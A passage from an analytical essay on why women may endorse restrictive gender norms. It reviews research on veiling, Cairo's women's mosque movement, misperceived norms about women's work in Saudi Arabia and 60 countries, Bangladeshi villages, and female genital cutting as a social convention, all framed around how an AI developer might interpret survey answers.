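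A natural experiment in Turkey comes closer to changing the terms of the bargain for otherwise similar women. *The Politics behind the Veil* (Aksoy and Gambetta, 2021) compares provinces where the Islamic party AKP narrowly won in 2004 with provinces where it narrowly lost. Women veiled far more in the provinces it won, including women who were not religious, and the difference was greater among poorer women. There was no such difference in regular prayer, which takes more effort and is harder for others to see. If the women had simply become more devout, they should also have prayed more. The pattern is consistent with women veiling for the benefits it could now bring them, although some may have been showing political support, since the less pious women who veiled were also more politically active.

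The Indian experiment that gave women their own bank accounts is a closer test than the comparison between provinces, because it directly changed the terms of the women's bargain and recorded what they said about the norms. The provincial comparison can't show how quickly any one woman changed, and it measures veil wearing rather than stated support for it.

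## Support from religious or moral conviction

Some women support a restrictive norm although they lose more from it than they gain, so their support is hard to explain as a patriarchal bargain. One of the 600 women in the invented country might have a good salary, a husband who would never stop her working, and friends who find the permission rule embarrassing. She agrees with the rule because she believes that God made the husband head of the family. She has thought about this for years and would still believe it if her friends dropped her.

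The anthropologist Saba Mahmood did fieldwork among women with convictions of this kind in five Cairo mosques between 1995 and 1997. Her article *Feminist Theory, Agency, and the Liberatory Subject* (2006) draws on this fieldwork and is an excerpt from her book *Politics of Piety* (2005).

### Learning to be shy

The women's mosque movement began 25 or 30 years before the book came out, when women started meeting at home, and later in mosques, to study the Quran and other religious texts. By 1995, almost every neighbourhood in Cairo, a city of eleven million, had lessons for women, and a popular teacher could draw 500 of them. Egyptian women had never before gathered in such numbers to teach each other doctrine, which had been taught by learned men. But the doctrine they taught made submission to God a central aim, and in many matters this meant submitting to men.

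Mahmood got to know four working women in their thirties who were especially accomplished in this way of life. None came from a devout family, and some had fought their relatives to become devout. One of them, Amal, was outspoken and confident but wanted to acquire shyness, a virtue her tradition expects of women in particular. She had once thought acting shy without feeling it would be hypocritical. Then a verse about a woman walking shyly towards Moses persuaded her that shyness was a good deed, so she could begin with the behaviour and let the feeling follow. Her friend Nama said the veil worked the same way. At first a woman is embarrassed to wear it, and people tell her she looks older and will never find a husband. She wears it because God commands it, and in time she feels uncomfortable without it.

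Mahmood traces this idea to Aristotle, who wrote that people become brave by doing brave things, much as they learn the lyre by playing it. Medieval Muslim thinkers such as al-Ghazali adopted it, and popular booklets in Cairo still recommended his exercises. On this view, the action comes before the preference, whereas pollsters usually assume that a woman has a preference and then acts on it. Amal also differs from Elster's fox because she set out to change her own desires, which Elster would call character planning.

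### Agency without resistance

Agency is a person's capacity to act and to bring about change, in the world or in herself. Mahmood argues that feminist scholars have tended to look for it only where women resist male authority. When educated Egyptian women took up the veil, researchers suggested that they did so to deter harassment on buses, save money on clothes or protest against Western culture. Many of the women said they veiled out of modesty, but the researchers paid little attention to this. Mahmood thinks they assumed that everybody wants to be free of subordination, when that desire also depends on history and culture. Amal worked hard on herself and changed as a result, but she wasn't resisting the norm of shyness. On Mahmood's account, a person can exercise agency as much by living up to a norm as by breaking it.

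Abir, another woman in the movement, is hard to describe as either obedient or rebellious. Her husband wanted a more stylish wife and disliked her face veil and her decision to train as a religious teacher. He told her that a good Muslim wife obeys, and threatened to marry a second wife. Most religious authorities would have agreed with him about the training, since they regard obedience to a husband as a duty and teaching as voluntary. Abir continued the course anyway. She prayed aloud for God to guide him and played taped sermons about hell on Fridays, when he was home. He eventually objected less and stopped drinking in the house. Abir might well have told a pollster that wives should obey their husbands, even though she defied her own on religious grounds.

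Mahmood says that explaining why a tradition has such force doesn't justify the tradition. She neither recommends the pious life nor asks anyone to stop criticising the movement's patriarchal character. She is also uneasy when people defend the veil as a woman's "free choice", because she doubts that a self exists before its social training and then selects its values. So a developer couldn't cite her as proof that these women freely chose submission. Her fieldwork shows that devotion to a restrictive norm can be deliberate and demanding, but not how common such devotion is, because she studied committed members of a movement and was less likely to meet women who had tried a few lessons and lost interest.

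Kelsy Burke's review, *Women's Agency in Gender-Traditional Religions* (2012), distinguishes four ways researchers have looked for agency among women like these. Some look for attempts to change the religion, some for reinterpretations of its teaching that make women feel stronger, and some for practical, non-religious benefits. A fourth approach, closest to Mahmood's, studies the different ways women comply. Abir's story would fit any of the four. She belonged to a movement that gave women a new role in mosques, she gained moral standing over her husband, her household became sober, and she did what she thought God required. A researcher who looks for only one of these could easily mistake it for the whole explanation.

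### Headship in belief and in practice

Conviction can also be sincere without having much effect on who makes the decisions. *Symbolic traditionalism and pragmatic egalitarianism* (Gallagher and Smith, 1999) draws on 265 interviews with American evangelicals in 23 states. Evangelical churches often teach male headship, the doctrine that a husband leads his family. Most interviewees affirmed headship as a symbol but ran their marriages on fairly equal terms. Gallagher and Smith suggest that the symbol helps evangelicals feel distinct from the culture around them.

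CBE International's *Book Review* of a later book by Gallagher reports that 21 per cent of the evangelicals in her survey said the husband was more likely to give in when couples disagreed, and over a third said both spouses were equally likely to. CBE campaigns for equality in marriage, so it has reason to welcome this. But Moore (2006), who defends headship, accepts Gallagher's finding and regrets it, remarking that earlier generations would have called such marriages feminist. Acceptance by both sides makes the finding more credible, although it still rests on what spouses say about themselves.

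This means an assistant could be stricter than the women whose answers it follows. A wife may sincerely agree that her husband is the head of the family but still be astonished if an assistant tells her to get his permission before applying for a job.

A believer may also have exceptions in mind that the survey question leaves out. MuslimMatters' *The Limits of Obedience in Marriage* (2025) explains the rules of the Hanafi school, one of the four main schools of Sunni law. Under these rules, a wife doesn't need her husband's permission to leave the house if staying would put her in danger, and she has no duty to have sex if it would harm her. A woman who accepts these rules might answer "agree" to a one-line question about permission, and so might a woman who thinks there are no exceptions.

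The developer also can't estimate how many women support restrictive norms out of conviction by counting the religious ones. Religious teaching and participation often reinforce traditional gender roles, but Glas, Spierings and Scheepers found in quantitative work on Arab countries that greater religiosity doesn't always go with less support for gender equality. Some devout women reject restrictive norms on religious grounds, and Mahmood mentions a movement in Iran that rereads sacred texts to find a more equal model of relations between women and men.

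### Four signs of conviction, and how they fail

A pollster could try to identify the women who support restrictive gender norms out of conviction by asking each one whether she has reasons for her view, knows of other ways to live, would keep the view if she could give it up without much hardship, and would let other women differ.

A woman's reasons are the easiest sign of conviction to ask about. A woman who explains that marriage is a covenant with God seems more convinced than one who says that this is just how things are done. The Cairo women made a similar distinction. In the second chapter of *Politics of Piety*, Hajja Nur criticises those who veil out of habit and miss the religious point. Mahmood finds the distinction as early as the thirteenth century, when the theologian al-Nawawi wrote that sitting in a mosque could be custom or worship, depending on the person's intention. But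 teachers supply reasons along with rules, so a fluent answer may show only that a woman had good teachers. A woman with no practice in arguing may hold her view just as deeply.

Knowledge of alternatives helps to rule out the simplest kind of adaptation, in which a woman accepts the only life she has heard of. Amal and Nama clearly had this knowledge, since they hadn't grown up in devout homes. But a woman who knows about another life may still reject it because she has no chance of living it. Familiarity with other ways of life can also increase support for a norm if a group uses the norm to distinguish itself from outsiders. And a woman who knows of no alternatives, because everyone in her village marries in the same way, might keep her view after learning how other people live.

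The best evidence that a woman's support for a restrictive norm isn't a bargain is that she keeps supporting it when she could easily abandon it. If she has her own income and somewhere safe to go, and still thinks that wives should ask permission, her husband's wages probably aren't the reason. But abandoning a norm is rarely easy in every respect. A wife with enough money to leave her husband may still lose her congregation, her friends and, as she sees it, her place in heaven. Long practice also makes a norm harder to abandon, because the discomfort that Nama described would discourage a woman from unveiling whether her original reasons were good or bad. An American wife who affirms headship but decides everything jointly with her husband gives up very little by affirming it, so her continued support is weak evidence of how strongly she holds the belief. Continued support is most informative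 when a woman sacrifices something to follow the norm and would lose very little by dropping it.

A woman's willingness to let others live differently might distinguish conviction from motives that depend on other people's compliance. The mother-in-law Kandiyoti describes needs her daughter-in-law to obey, and a convention lasts only while other families follow it. A woman with a conviction about her own marriage needs nobody else to share it. Hamida Khala, for example, regretted giving up the veil but opposed making it compulsory. Yet many sincere believers think a rule applies to everyone. Women in the Cairo movement considered it a duty to urge others towards piety, and one of them might tell a stranger on a bus to veil. It would be strange to call her less convinced for that. A better question is whether she would stop at persuasion or let husbands and the law use force, but her answer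 would be better evidence of how she would treat other women than of how she came to her own view.

Combining the signs helps, though perhaps not by much. Suppose that 180 of the 600 women agree out of conviction, and that a sign appears in 80 per cent of them and in 30 per cent of the other 420. Then 144 convinced women and 126 others show it, so the proportion of convinced women among those with the sign is:

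144 / (144 + 126) ≈ 53 per cent

If a second sign is equally good and independent of the first, about 115 convinced women and 38 others show both, and the proportion who are convinced rises from 53 to 75 per cent. But the signs may not be independent, because schooling can give a woman both reasons and knowledge of other lives. If exactly the same women show both signs, the second adds nothing and the figure stays at 53 per cent. Even if the signs are independent, a pollster who required both would miss about 65 of the 180 convinced women. The calculation also treats each woman as either convinced or not, though many probably both believe in the rule and benefit from it.

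### Convictions learned under unequal power

Liberal feminists would still object even if the pollster could identify every convinced woman. A girl may hear from her parents and preachers that wives should obey their husbands, and see what happens to wives who don't. She can grow up to believe this with complete sincerity, but inequality helped produce her conviction, so it is poor evidence that the inequality is good for her. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Marina Oshana's stronger view that severe outside constraints destroy a person's autonomy, whatever she believes, by taking away her control over the direction of her life.

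Mahmood replies that people learn to want freedom too. If every desire is formed in a particular society, we can't treat the wish for equality as natural and explain only the wish to submit. As someone with a history in feminist politics, she asks herself whether valuing equality in her own life tells her that it would be fulfilling for everyone else. Lemay (2020), in *Erreur de diagnostic*, connects this challenge with the risk of diagnosing adaptive preferences where there are none. She cites Narayan's complaint that Western feminists exaggerate constraint in other cultures and underestimate it in their own. One of Lemay's examples of a possible adaptive preference is a Western woman who risks her health for cosmetic surgery.

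This is a good answer to anyone who dismisses a conviction just because it was taught. It is less effective against the point about power, because people learn their convictions under very different conditions. A daughter of egalitarian parents who becomes devout may face arguments at home, while a daughter of strict parents who rejects her husband's authority may risk a beating. We can ask how safely any woman, including the 400 who disagreed with the permission rule, could have come to the opposite view. The Cairo women do fairly well by this standard, since some of them became devout against their families' wishes. But Nama's remark about never finding a husband suggests that they were still under strong pressure to marry.

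Other critics accept that such women are sincere but dispute what follows from it. *Mahmood, Liberalism, and Agency* (2016) argues that Mahmood caricatures liberalism as merely procedural, when it is also firmly committed to people's basic rights. On this view, a practice that overrides a person's moral and political standing cannot be defended on the grounds that some form of flourishing requires it. *Unfree Agents*, a conference paper about Mahmood's book, argues that feminists can keep the idea of liberation and drop the talk of saving Muslim women that accompanied the war in Afghanistan. Lemay similarly defends a weak universalism that she thinks can avoid imperialism. A liberal of this kind could help one of the 600 ask her husband about the clinic job and still object to a rule requiring all the other wives to ask.

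## Support that rests on misjudging what others think

Some of the 600 women who agreed with the permission rule may not support it at all. One of them, a 30-year-old shop assistant, thinks a wife should decide for herself whether to work. She has never heard another woman on her street say so, and when the pollster calls, she gives the answer she thinks any respectable woman would give. The economist Timur Kuran called this preference falsification. As Bursztyn, González and Yanagizawa-Drott summarize it in *Misperceived Social Norms* (2020), social acceptability influences the preferences people state in public, so these may differ from the ones they hold privately.

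A woman can falsify her preference while judging other people's views correctly. For example, she may praise a rule because her employer is listening, even though she knows that her neighbours dislike it as much as she does. In pluralistic ignorance, people also misjudge what others think. If many women in a neighbourhood hide their dislike of a rule, each hears only agreement, concludes that she is unusual and keeps hiding her opinion. Kuran described the late Soviet regime in these terms, since many people opposed it but believed that others supported it. In 1968, most white Americans greatly overestimated how many other whites favoured racial segregation.

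Polls can make the mistake worse. Even if 250 of the 600 women privately reject the permission rule, the newspapers will report that 60 per cent of women support it. The shop assistant reads this, or hears the figure from an AI assistant, and decides that she was right to keep quiet.

### How a wrong guess keeps a woman at home

The same mistake can also affect what a woman does. Suppose that she values a job at 1, and that she expects other people's disapproval to cost her 4 times the share of people who disapprove. If she believes that 60 per cent of people approve of wives working, taking the job is worth:

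1 − 4 × 0.4 = −0.6

So she stays at home. If she learns that 80 per cent approve, it is worth:

1 − 4 × 0.2 = +0.2

Now she takes the job, although neither she nor her neighbours have changed their own views. She breaks even when 75 per cent approve, so a smaller correction to her estimate, from 60 to 70 per cent, would have left her at home. She already believed that most people were on her side, but underestimating the size of that majority was enough to keep her from taking the job.

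The correction from 60 to 80 per cent changes the decision only for women who value the job at between 0.8 and 1.6. A woman who values it at 2 would have taken it anyway, and one who values it at 0.5 would stay at home either way. The example also gives everyone's disapproval equal weight, but a wife who worries mainly about her mother-in-law may not care what 80 per cent of the country thinks.

### Husbands in Riyadh

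Bursztyn, González and Yanagizawa-Drott tested the idea on husbands in Saudi Arabia, who commonly have the final say on whether their wives work. In October 2017, they brought 500 married men aged 18 to 35, all with at least some college education, to a hotel in Riyadh in groups of about 30. The men in each group came from the same area, and each knew 15 of the others on average. They sat so that nobody could see his neighbour's screen, and answered anonymously whether women should be allowed to work outside the home. Each man then guessed how many of the others had said yes, with a $20 gift card for the closest guess.

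In all, 87 per cent of the men agreed. Their average guess was 63 per cent, and 72 per cent of them guessed too low. Bursztyn and colleagues call this pluralistic ignorance, but at least half of the men guessed that two-thirds or more of the room would agree. Most of them were therefore like the woman in the example, who knew that a majority agreed with her but underestimated its size.

The researchers then showed a randomly chosen half of the men charts of how their own group had answered. Every man could choose between a $5 gift card and signing his wife up for a service that matches Saudi women with employers. Of the men who saw no charts, 23 per cent chose the service, compared with 32 per cent of those who saw them. Among men who had not overestimated support, the charts raised sign-ups from 21 to 34 per cent. Among those who had overestimated it, sign-ups went from 31 to 28 per cent,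 a change that could easily be due to chance. One would expect this pattern if the men were responding to a corrected belief, although the difference between the two groups' responses was not statistically significant.

Three to five months later, the researchers telephoned the men again and could match 381 of them to their earlier answers:

| What the husband reported | Without the charts | With the charts |
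|---|---|---|
| His wife had applied for a job outside the home | 5.8% | 16.2% |
| She had been interviewed for one | 1.1% | 5.8% |
| She was working outside the home | 7.4% | 9.4% |
| He would sign her up for driving lessons | 65% | 76% |

The difference in employment was too small to distinguish from chance in a sample of this size, but the other three differences were statistically significant. Men who had seen the charts still gave a higher estimate of how many of their neighbours supported women's work, 57 per cent compared with 44 per cent among men who had not. Husbands reported all of this, so it is uncertain how many of the wives had wanted a job all along. Some of the extra applications may also have been due to the matching service itself.

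In a separate trial, a survey company offered 291 women a day's work, either telephoning people from home or interviewing them in shopping malls for 20 per cent more pay. Before the women chose, the company told about half of them that 82 per cent of young married Saudi men thought women should be allowed to work outside the home. That raised the share who chose the mall from 18 to 33 per cent, and the share who turned up there from 15 to 27 per cent. The trial measured women's own choices, though a single day's work is a much smaller decision than a career.

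The 82 per cent came from a national survey of about 1,500 men, 92 per cent of whom underestimated the true figure. A list experiment in the same survey put support at 80 per cent, so few of the men seem to have been telling the researchers what they thought they wanted to hear. Men may underestimate support partly because they seldom discuss the subject. In a later survey of 703 men, 59 per cent said that their male friends and relatives rarely or very rarely discussed it. Men who very rarely discussed it underestimated support by 40 percentage points on average, compared with 4 points for those who discussed it very often. But a man who wrongly expects disapproval also has a reason to avoid the subject, so underestimating support could be partly why men don't discuss it.

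The Saudi results are often relevant to women's lives but less informative about women's survey answers, because the researchers measured men's opinions, and 92 per cent of Saudi women in another survey, the Arab Barometer, already supported women's freedom to work. In this case, the anonymous survey was a good guide to opinion, but everyday behaviour was not. Only 4 per cent of the men in the national survey had a wife who worked outside the home, and anyone inferring Saudi values from that figure would have wrongly concluded that most young husbands opposed women's work.

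Support for women's right to work may also be shallower than these figures suggest, because a person can think that women should be allowed to work and also that a mother's job is bad for her children. *Perceptions of Norms about Working Mothers* put two of the same questions to male and female students at King Saud University in Riyadh, and largely confirmed that they underestimated each other's support. The results were markedly different for three other questions about how women's work affects the family.

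### Guesses in 60 countries

Bursztyn, Cappelen and colleagues studied how common such mistakes are in *How Are Gender Norms Perceived?* (2023, revised January 2026). They used the Gallup World Poll to survey 66,214 people in 60 countries. One randomly chosen group said whether they agreed that "Women should have the freedom to work outside of the home", then guessed how many of 100 random men and how many of 100 random women in their country would agree.

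In all 60 countries, most people, and most women, agreed that women should be free to work. The average across countries was 94 per cent among women and 88 per cent among men. Women's support was lowest in Pakistan, at 68 per cent, and Indonesia, at 73 per cent. Women were more supportive than men almost everywhere, with the largest gaps in Jordan (89 per cent of women and 58 per cent of men) and Algeria (85 and 54 per cent). A developer who deferred to the majority of women on this subject would therefore endorse the freedom to work in every country. The permission rule is a slightly different matter, because a woman could believe in that freedom and still think that a wife should ask first.

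People underestimated support in every country, by 21 percentage points on average. They underestimated men's support by 29 points and women's by 13. More than 70 per cent of people underestimated men's support in 51 of the countries and women's support in none. So if women in these countries are hiding their support for women's work, it is more likely because they misjudge men than because they misjudge each other.

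Respondents in the other group answered a question about affirmative action, and they sometimes erred in the opposite direction. In Poland, 35 per cent of women thought governments and companies should give women priority when hiring leaders, but people guessed 33 points higher. Outsiders can evidently overestimate women's support for feminist demands as well as for traditional views.

### Three sources of error

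Bursztyn, Cappelen and colleagues consider three main reasons why the guesses might be wrong. False consensus is the tendency to think that others share one's own opinion. Minority overweighting is the tendency to overestimate how common the less popular view is. Gender stereotyping here means exaggerating how much men and women disagree.

An example with invented numbers shows how a researcher can tell these apart. Suppose that 80 per cent of people in a country support women's freedom to work, and that each person's guess is:

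80 + (5 if she agrees, −5 if she disagrees) + 0.3 × (50 − 80)

The middle term is false consensus and the last term is minority overweighting, which pulls every guess towards 50. A supporter guesses 76 per cent and an opponent 66 per cent, for an average of 74. False consensus produces the 10-point gap between them. It also raises the average guess by 3 points, because there are four times as many supporters as opponents, while minority overweighting lowers the average by 9. Stereotyping would make the difference between people's guesses about men and their guesses about women larger than the real one.

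All three were common in the survey. Supporters generally guessed higher than opponents, almost 80 per cent of respondents overestimated the minority view on women's work, and about 65 per cent overestimated the difference between the sexes. The researchers compared countries to find out which mattered most. If false consensus had been the stronger influence, guesses would have risen by more than 10 points for every 10-point rise in actual support. They rose by only about 7, which is consistent with minority overweighting being stronger. The comparison also suggested that people would think women were about 18 points more supportive than men even in a country where support was equal. When the researchers removed minority overweighting and stereotyping from their model, the predicted errors almost disappeared.

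The evidence for minority overweighting is weaker than the evidence for stereotyping. Random errors in measuring people's beliefs could also flatten the relationship between guesses and actual support, and the researchers call this part of their evidence suggestive. Some underestimation is almost unavoidable when support is so high. In the United States, recorded support for women's freedom to work was 100 per cent, so any wrong guess had to be too low.

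It is also unclear how much these guesses affect women's lives. Among women of working age, those who thought support was 20 percentage points higher were 1 to 3 percentage points more likely to work for an employer, depending on which other factors the researchers took into account. This may be because women with jobs meet more people who approve of women working.

### When the guess may be right

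When people say they believe one thing and others think they believe another, the others may be right. Kilgallen and colleagues interviewed married couples in Tanzania and found that wives thought their husbands far more accepting of wife-beating than the husbands said they were. If the husbands were only giving the respectable answer, a campaign to reassure women about men's views would mislead the women.

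Husbands probably have more to hide about violence than about jobs. On women's work, Bursztyn, Cappelen and colleagues found that answers did not depend on the interviewer's sex. It also made little difference whether they asked how many people "will say that they agree" or how many "will truly agree". These results are reassuring, but the second shows only that respondents didn't expect others to lie. Tanzania had the largest error of the 60 countries, where people underestimated support for women's work by 33 points. Asking wives there about their husbands would help show how much of that gap is a real mistake.

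### Corrections in Indonesia and Colombia

Researchers have since tried corrections in other countries, including Indonesia, where Cameron, Suarez and Setyonaluri (2024) gave people accurate information about support for women's work in an online experiment. Bursztyn, Cappelen and colleagues report that this affected choices related to employment. Indonesia is a hard place to test corrections because the accurate figure is less surprising and less encouraging there than in most countries. In the 60-country survey, it had the smallest average error, at 7 points, and the second-lowest support, at 66 per cent.

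Boltz, Bustelo and colleagues (2026), in *Norms Behind Closed Doors*, studied 1,732 couples with young children in Bogotá, Colombia. Almost everyone supported mothers having jobs, but both men and women underestimated how much other people, especially fathers, supported it, and they were often wrong about their own partner. The researchers gave a random group personalised feedback on local attitudes, which made participants' guesses more accurate but didn't change their own opinions. Men who received the feedback became 9 percentage points more likely to put their wife first for a scarce opportunity to advance her career.

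The women's own choices hardly changed, although those who received the feedback reported searching harder for work. According to Boltz and colleagues, the effects were concentrated among women already in the labour market. A mother who has no childcare, or who prefers to be at home, gains little from learning that her neighbours would approve if she worked. As in the Saudi result, men's mistaken beliefs seem to be an important restriction on women. Correcting those beliefs can give a woman more freedom to act without showing what she wants.

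### Villages where the restriction has real support

The strongest counter-evidence comes from rural Bangladesh. Iversen, Barooah and colleagues, in *Intricate Dawn or Window for Rapid, Transformative Change?*, worked with husbands and wives from 903 households in 50 north-western villages. Each woman said what she thought about her own work, property and movements, and each man answered about his wife. The shares who approved varied enormously with the activity:

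| Activity | Women who approved | Men who approved |
|---|---|---|
| Helping to decide which fish to farm | 99% | 99% |
| Owning or co-owning a fish pond | 95% | 90% |
| Seeking healthcare without asking permission | 81% | 90% |
| Visiting female friends in the village | 50% | 50% |
| Doing any work outside the home | 45% | 41% |
| Going to the market alone without asking permission | 34% | 28% |
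| Running a business outside the home | 32% | 27% |
| Selling fish at a local market | 21% | 17% |

More than nine in ten women also approved of women earning an income at home, so most women who withheld approval for outside work were not opposed to women earning money or owning property. Iversen and colleagues suggest people may worry about women's safety when they work alone, or about the low status of jobs such as selling fish. They point out that garment factories, where women work together, have drawn very large numbers of Bangladeshi women out of the home.

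Bangladesh is also one of the 60 countries in which a national majority supported women's freedom to work. This is compatible with the village results because the villages are more conservative than many other parts of the country, and agreeing with a general freedom is easier than approving of a particular job for oneself or one's wife. Respondents in the villages could also say they neither agreed nor disagreed, so some who didn't approve may not have objected.

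The villagers' guesses about each other differed from those in Riyadh. Participants could earn up to a day's farm wage for correctly naming the most common answer among other women and men in their village. The average errors were small for most activities, but where they were larger, people tended to overestimate support for women's freedom. On outside work in general, 63 per cent of women thought the most common answer among other women was favourable, but only 45 per cent approved themselves.

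Iversen and colleagues attribute the errors mainly to false consensus. People who held the majority view usually judged it correctly, while those in the minority tended to think that most of the village agreed with them. This is plausible in small communities where people know each other well, but the method leaves some doubt. With five possible answers, "agree" could be the most common in a village where only 45 per cent of women approve, and women who named it would be right. Villages also differ, so a woman who approves of outside work may live in one where most women do. Her guess could then be accurate and still look like false consensus in the combined figures.

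An accurate correction in these villages could discourage women from working. Take a woman who values a job at 2 and believes that 63 per cent of people approve. With the same social cost as before, the job is worth:

2 − 4 × 0.37 = +0.52

If she learns that only 45 per cent approve, it is worth:

2 − 4 × 0.55 = −0.20

She would now stay at home. Iversen and colleagues conclude that correcting beliefs would help little there. They recommend extending the exceptions people already accept, for instance from seeking healthcare to visiting friends and then to going to the market.

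Even where a majority really supports a restriction, its opinion can change quickly. An earlier survey of the same region, this time about women in general, interviewed a man and a woman in each of about 3,500 households in 2021 and again in 2023. Men's support for women owning ponds rose from 52 to 64 per cent, and women's rose 5 points from 62 per cent. But the share of women who favoured women working full-time in fish farming fell more than 10 points from 52 per cent, and men's support fell too. Men's approval of women selling fish at market almost doubled, but from only 2 per cent, while women's slipped from 7 per cent.

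These shifts may not all be changes of mind. About two-thirds of the households were in areas where a development programme was promoting women's role in fish farming, and a different company carried out each round of interviews. If the fall in support for full-time work is real, it may be because some women had seen more of the work and didn't like it. An AI developer should give more respect to a view learned that way than to one based on misjudging what the neighbours think.

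### Checking whether there is a mistake to correct

The pollster in the invented country could look for misjudgement by measuring how many women say they support the permission rule, how many privately support it, and how many women they think support it. Suppose 60 per cent agree in the direct poll. If a list experiment puts private support at 35 per cent and women guess 65 per cent on average, many of them are probably going along with a majority that doesn't exist. If the list experiment gives 58 per cent and the average guess is 60, they have judged their neighbours accurately. The pollster would need to interview far more than 1,000 women, because list experiments are so imprecise.

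Publishing the private figure would help most if it is 35 per cent, provided that women trust it and that disapproval is what holds them back. The figure also has to describe the people whose approval they need. A wife in a conservative village gains little from knowing that women in the capital reject the rule, and she could get into trouble if she acted on it. If private support is 58 per cent, an honest campaign would have to tell women that most of them do think a wife should ask her husband. They might still think so partly because they have adapted to their circumstances or depend on a husband's wages, but correcting their beliefs about each other wouldn't change either.

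## Female genital cutting and the social expectations behind it

Correcting women's beliefs about their neighbours can't help when those beliefs are accurate. Under a social convention, a mother may correctly expect other families to follow a custom, and may follow it too because she fears what will happen to her daughter if their family is the exception. Researchers have applied the idea of convention most thoroughly to female genital cutting, the removal or injury of part of a girl's external genitals for non-medical reasons. UN agencies call it female genital mutilation, and many people who practise it call it circumcision.

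More than 230 million girls and women are living with the consequences of female genital cutting, and another 4.5 million girls were at risk in 2026, many of them under five, according to UNICEF's *Over four million girls still risk female genital mutilation* (2026). The practice can cause infections, heavy bleeding and complications in childbirth, and some girls die from it. A woman who tells an interviewer that it should continue is stating an external preference, because the cutting will be done to someone else, usually a child.

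### Where women want it to continue

Across the countries with data, 67 per cent of women and girls and 63 per cent of men and boys opposed female genital cutting, according to UN News (2016). But in Guinea, only 21 per cent of women and girls opposed it, compared with 38 per cent of men and boys. In Sierra Leone, the figures were 23 and 40 per cent, and UNICEF found in a 2017 survey that women there were still more likely than men to support the practice. In Mali, however, fewer than one in five women think the practice should stop, and even fewer men do, according to UNICEF's *Female Genital Mutilation in Mali*.

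Low opposition to female genital cutting doesn't always mean majority support, because women can also say that it depends or that they aren't sure. In 2013, 65 per cent of women in The Gambia wanted the practice to continue. *Navigating the politics of backlash* (Somji, 2025) reports that by 2020, 46 per cent wanted it to continue and 46 per cent wanted it to stop. That year, 73 per cent of women aged 15 to 49 had undergone it.

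### Why one family can't stop alone

In *Ending Footbinding and Infibulation*, the political scientist Gerry Mackie (1996) tried to explain why loving parents keep up a practice that harms their daughters, and how it can end quickly after lasting for centuries. He used footbinding in China as a precedent. In one rural area south of Beijing, nearly every family bound its daughters' feet in 1889, and by 1919 hardly any did. Chinese reformers had told parents that the rest of the world didn't bind feet and had explained the advantages of natural feet. They had also formed associations whose members pledged not to bind their daughters' feet or let their sons marry women with bound feet.

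Mackie argued that footbinding and genital cutting were both conventions of the marriage market. Suppose that two families each have a son and a daughter, and each hopes to marry its daughter to the other's son. The marriage is worth 10 to the daughter's family, and cutting costs 3 in pain and danger to her health. A family that cuts its own daughter insists on a cut bride for its son, while a family that doesn't will accept either. The first number in each cell is what family A gets, and the second is what family B gets:

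| | Family B cuts | Family B doesn't cut |
|---|---|---|
| Family A cuts | 7, 7 | 7, 0 |
| Family A doesn't cut | 0, 7 | 10, 10 |

If both families cut their daughters, each gets 10 from marriage minus 3 for the harm of cutting, which leaves 7. A family that stops alone can't marry off its daughter and gets 0. Neither family will stop first, although each would get 10 if they stopped together.

With a hundred families, the result depends on how many have already stopped. If a share *s* of them accept uncut brides, an uncut daughter has a chance *s* of marrying, and leaving her uncut is worth:

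10 × *s*

Cutting a daughter is still worth 7, so the tipping point is *s* = 0.7. If 65 of the 100 families stop, each gets only 6.5 and has a reason to cut its next daughter. If 75 stop, each gets 7.5, so the other 25 do better by joining them, and the practice ends.

But a campaign can start with far fewer than 70 families. If 20 families promise to marry their children to one another, each of their uncut daughters can find a husband within the group, and each family gets 10. These families have a reason to recruit others, since a larger group gives their children more choice of spouse.

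The calculation assumes that parents see cutting only as a harm, but according to Somji, 53 per cent of Gambian women believe that their religion requires it. If a mother values fulfilling that duty at 4, a village where everyone cuts is worth 10 − 3 + 4 = 11 to her, compared with 10 for a village where everyone has stopped, so she would turn down the promise even if every neighbour were ready to make it.

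### Public promises in Senegal

Tostan, an organisation that runs long courses in Senegalese villages on health, human rights and other subjects, became the best-known example of Mackie's approach. In 1997, women who had taken its classes in the village of Malicounda Bambara announced that they had given up cutting. Demba Diawara, an imam from another village, pointed out that one village could hardly stop by itself because people married outside their own villages. He talked to his relatives elsewhere, and in 1998 a group of 13 villages jointly declared an end to cutting.

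The classes can change what parents want for their daughters, and the declaration can change what parents expect from each other. A mother who has watched the families of her daughter's likely husbands promise to abandon cutting has less reason to fear that they will reject her daughter for being uncut.

Diop, Askew and colleagues compared 20 villages that took part in Tostan's programme with 20 that did not, before and after the classes. Women's approval of cutting fell further in the programme villages. A long-term evaluation for UNICEF in 2008 found that cutting was less than half as common among daughters in villages that had taken the course and pledged to stop as in comparison villages, though some families had continued despite the pledge.

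These are large differences, but nobody assigned villages to the programme at random, and those that welcomed Tostan may have been more willing to stop anyway. The researchers also relied on what mothers told them. Any mother might have hidden cutting because Senegal outlawed it in 1999, and mothers whose villages had publicly promised to stop had another reason to hide it. Some daughters were also young enough that their families could still cut them later. When Berg and Denison reviewed prevention programmes in 2012, they found only eight controlled before-and-after studies and considered the evidence weak.

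A promise to stop cutting probably does less to end the practice when it comes from the women who do the cutting than when it comes from parents. In 2013, an elderly Gambian cutter named Yassin Fatty took part in a "dropping-the-knife" ceremony, and the organisers gave her money to start a bakery. Ten years later, she was one of the first three people convicted under the country's ban. Somji recounts that she told a reporter she wouldn't give up her grandparents' practice even for "a bag of money". Parents had also kept asking for her services, as Mackie would have expected, because her promise didn't make uncut girls easier to marry.

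### Villages that cut only some of their daughters

If cutting were a simple marriage convention, nearly all families in a community should do it or nearly none. Efferson, Vogt and colleagues (2015) tested this in 45 communities in the Sudanese state of Gezira, in *Female genital cutting is not a social coordination norm*. Parents might have lied about an illegal or embarrassing practice, so the researchers checked whether girls starting school had henna on their feet, which families there apply when a girl is cut. The share of girls with henna varied gradually across communities instead of clustering at the two extremes, and there was no sign of a tipping point. Many families had evidently left their daughters uncut while their neighbours continued the practice.

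Evidence from West Africa also suggests that families decide for themselves. *All in the Family* (Bellemare, Novak and Steinmetz, 2015) used surveys of more than 310,000 women in 13 countries. On average, 87 per cent of the variation in whether women wanted the practice to continue was due to differences between individuals and households, so differences between villages or regions accounted for little of it. This is a weaker test than the Sudanese one because it measures opinions, and under a convention women with very different opinions may all do the same thing.

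The Sudanese result rules out the simple version of Mackie's model, but families could still be influencing one another if they differ in how many others must stop before they will. Suppose that in a village of 100 families, 30 will stop whatever the others do, 40 will stop once half the village has, and 30 will never stop. Only the first 30 stop, so the cutting rate can stay at 70 per cent indefinitely. If a campaign persuades 20 of the middle group to stop regardless, half the village has stopped, so the other 20 in that group follow and the rate settles at 30 per cent.

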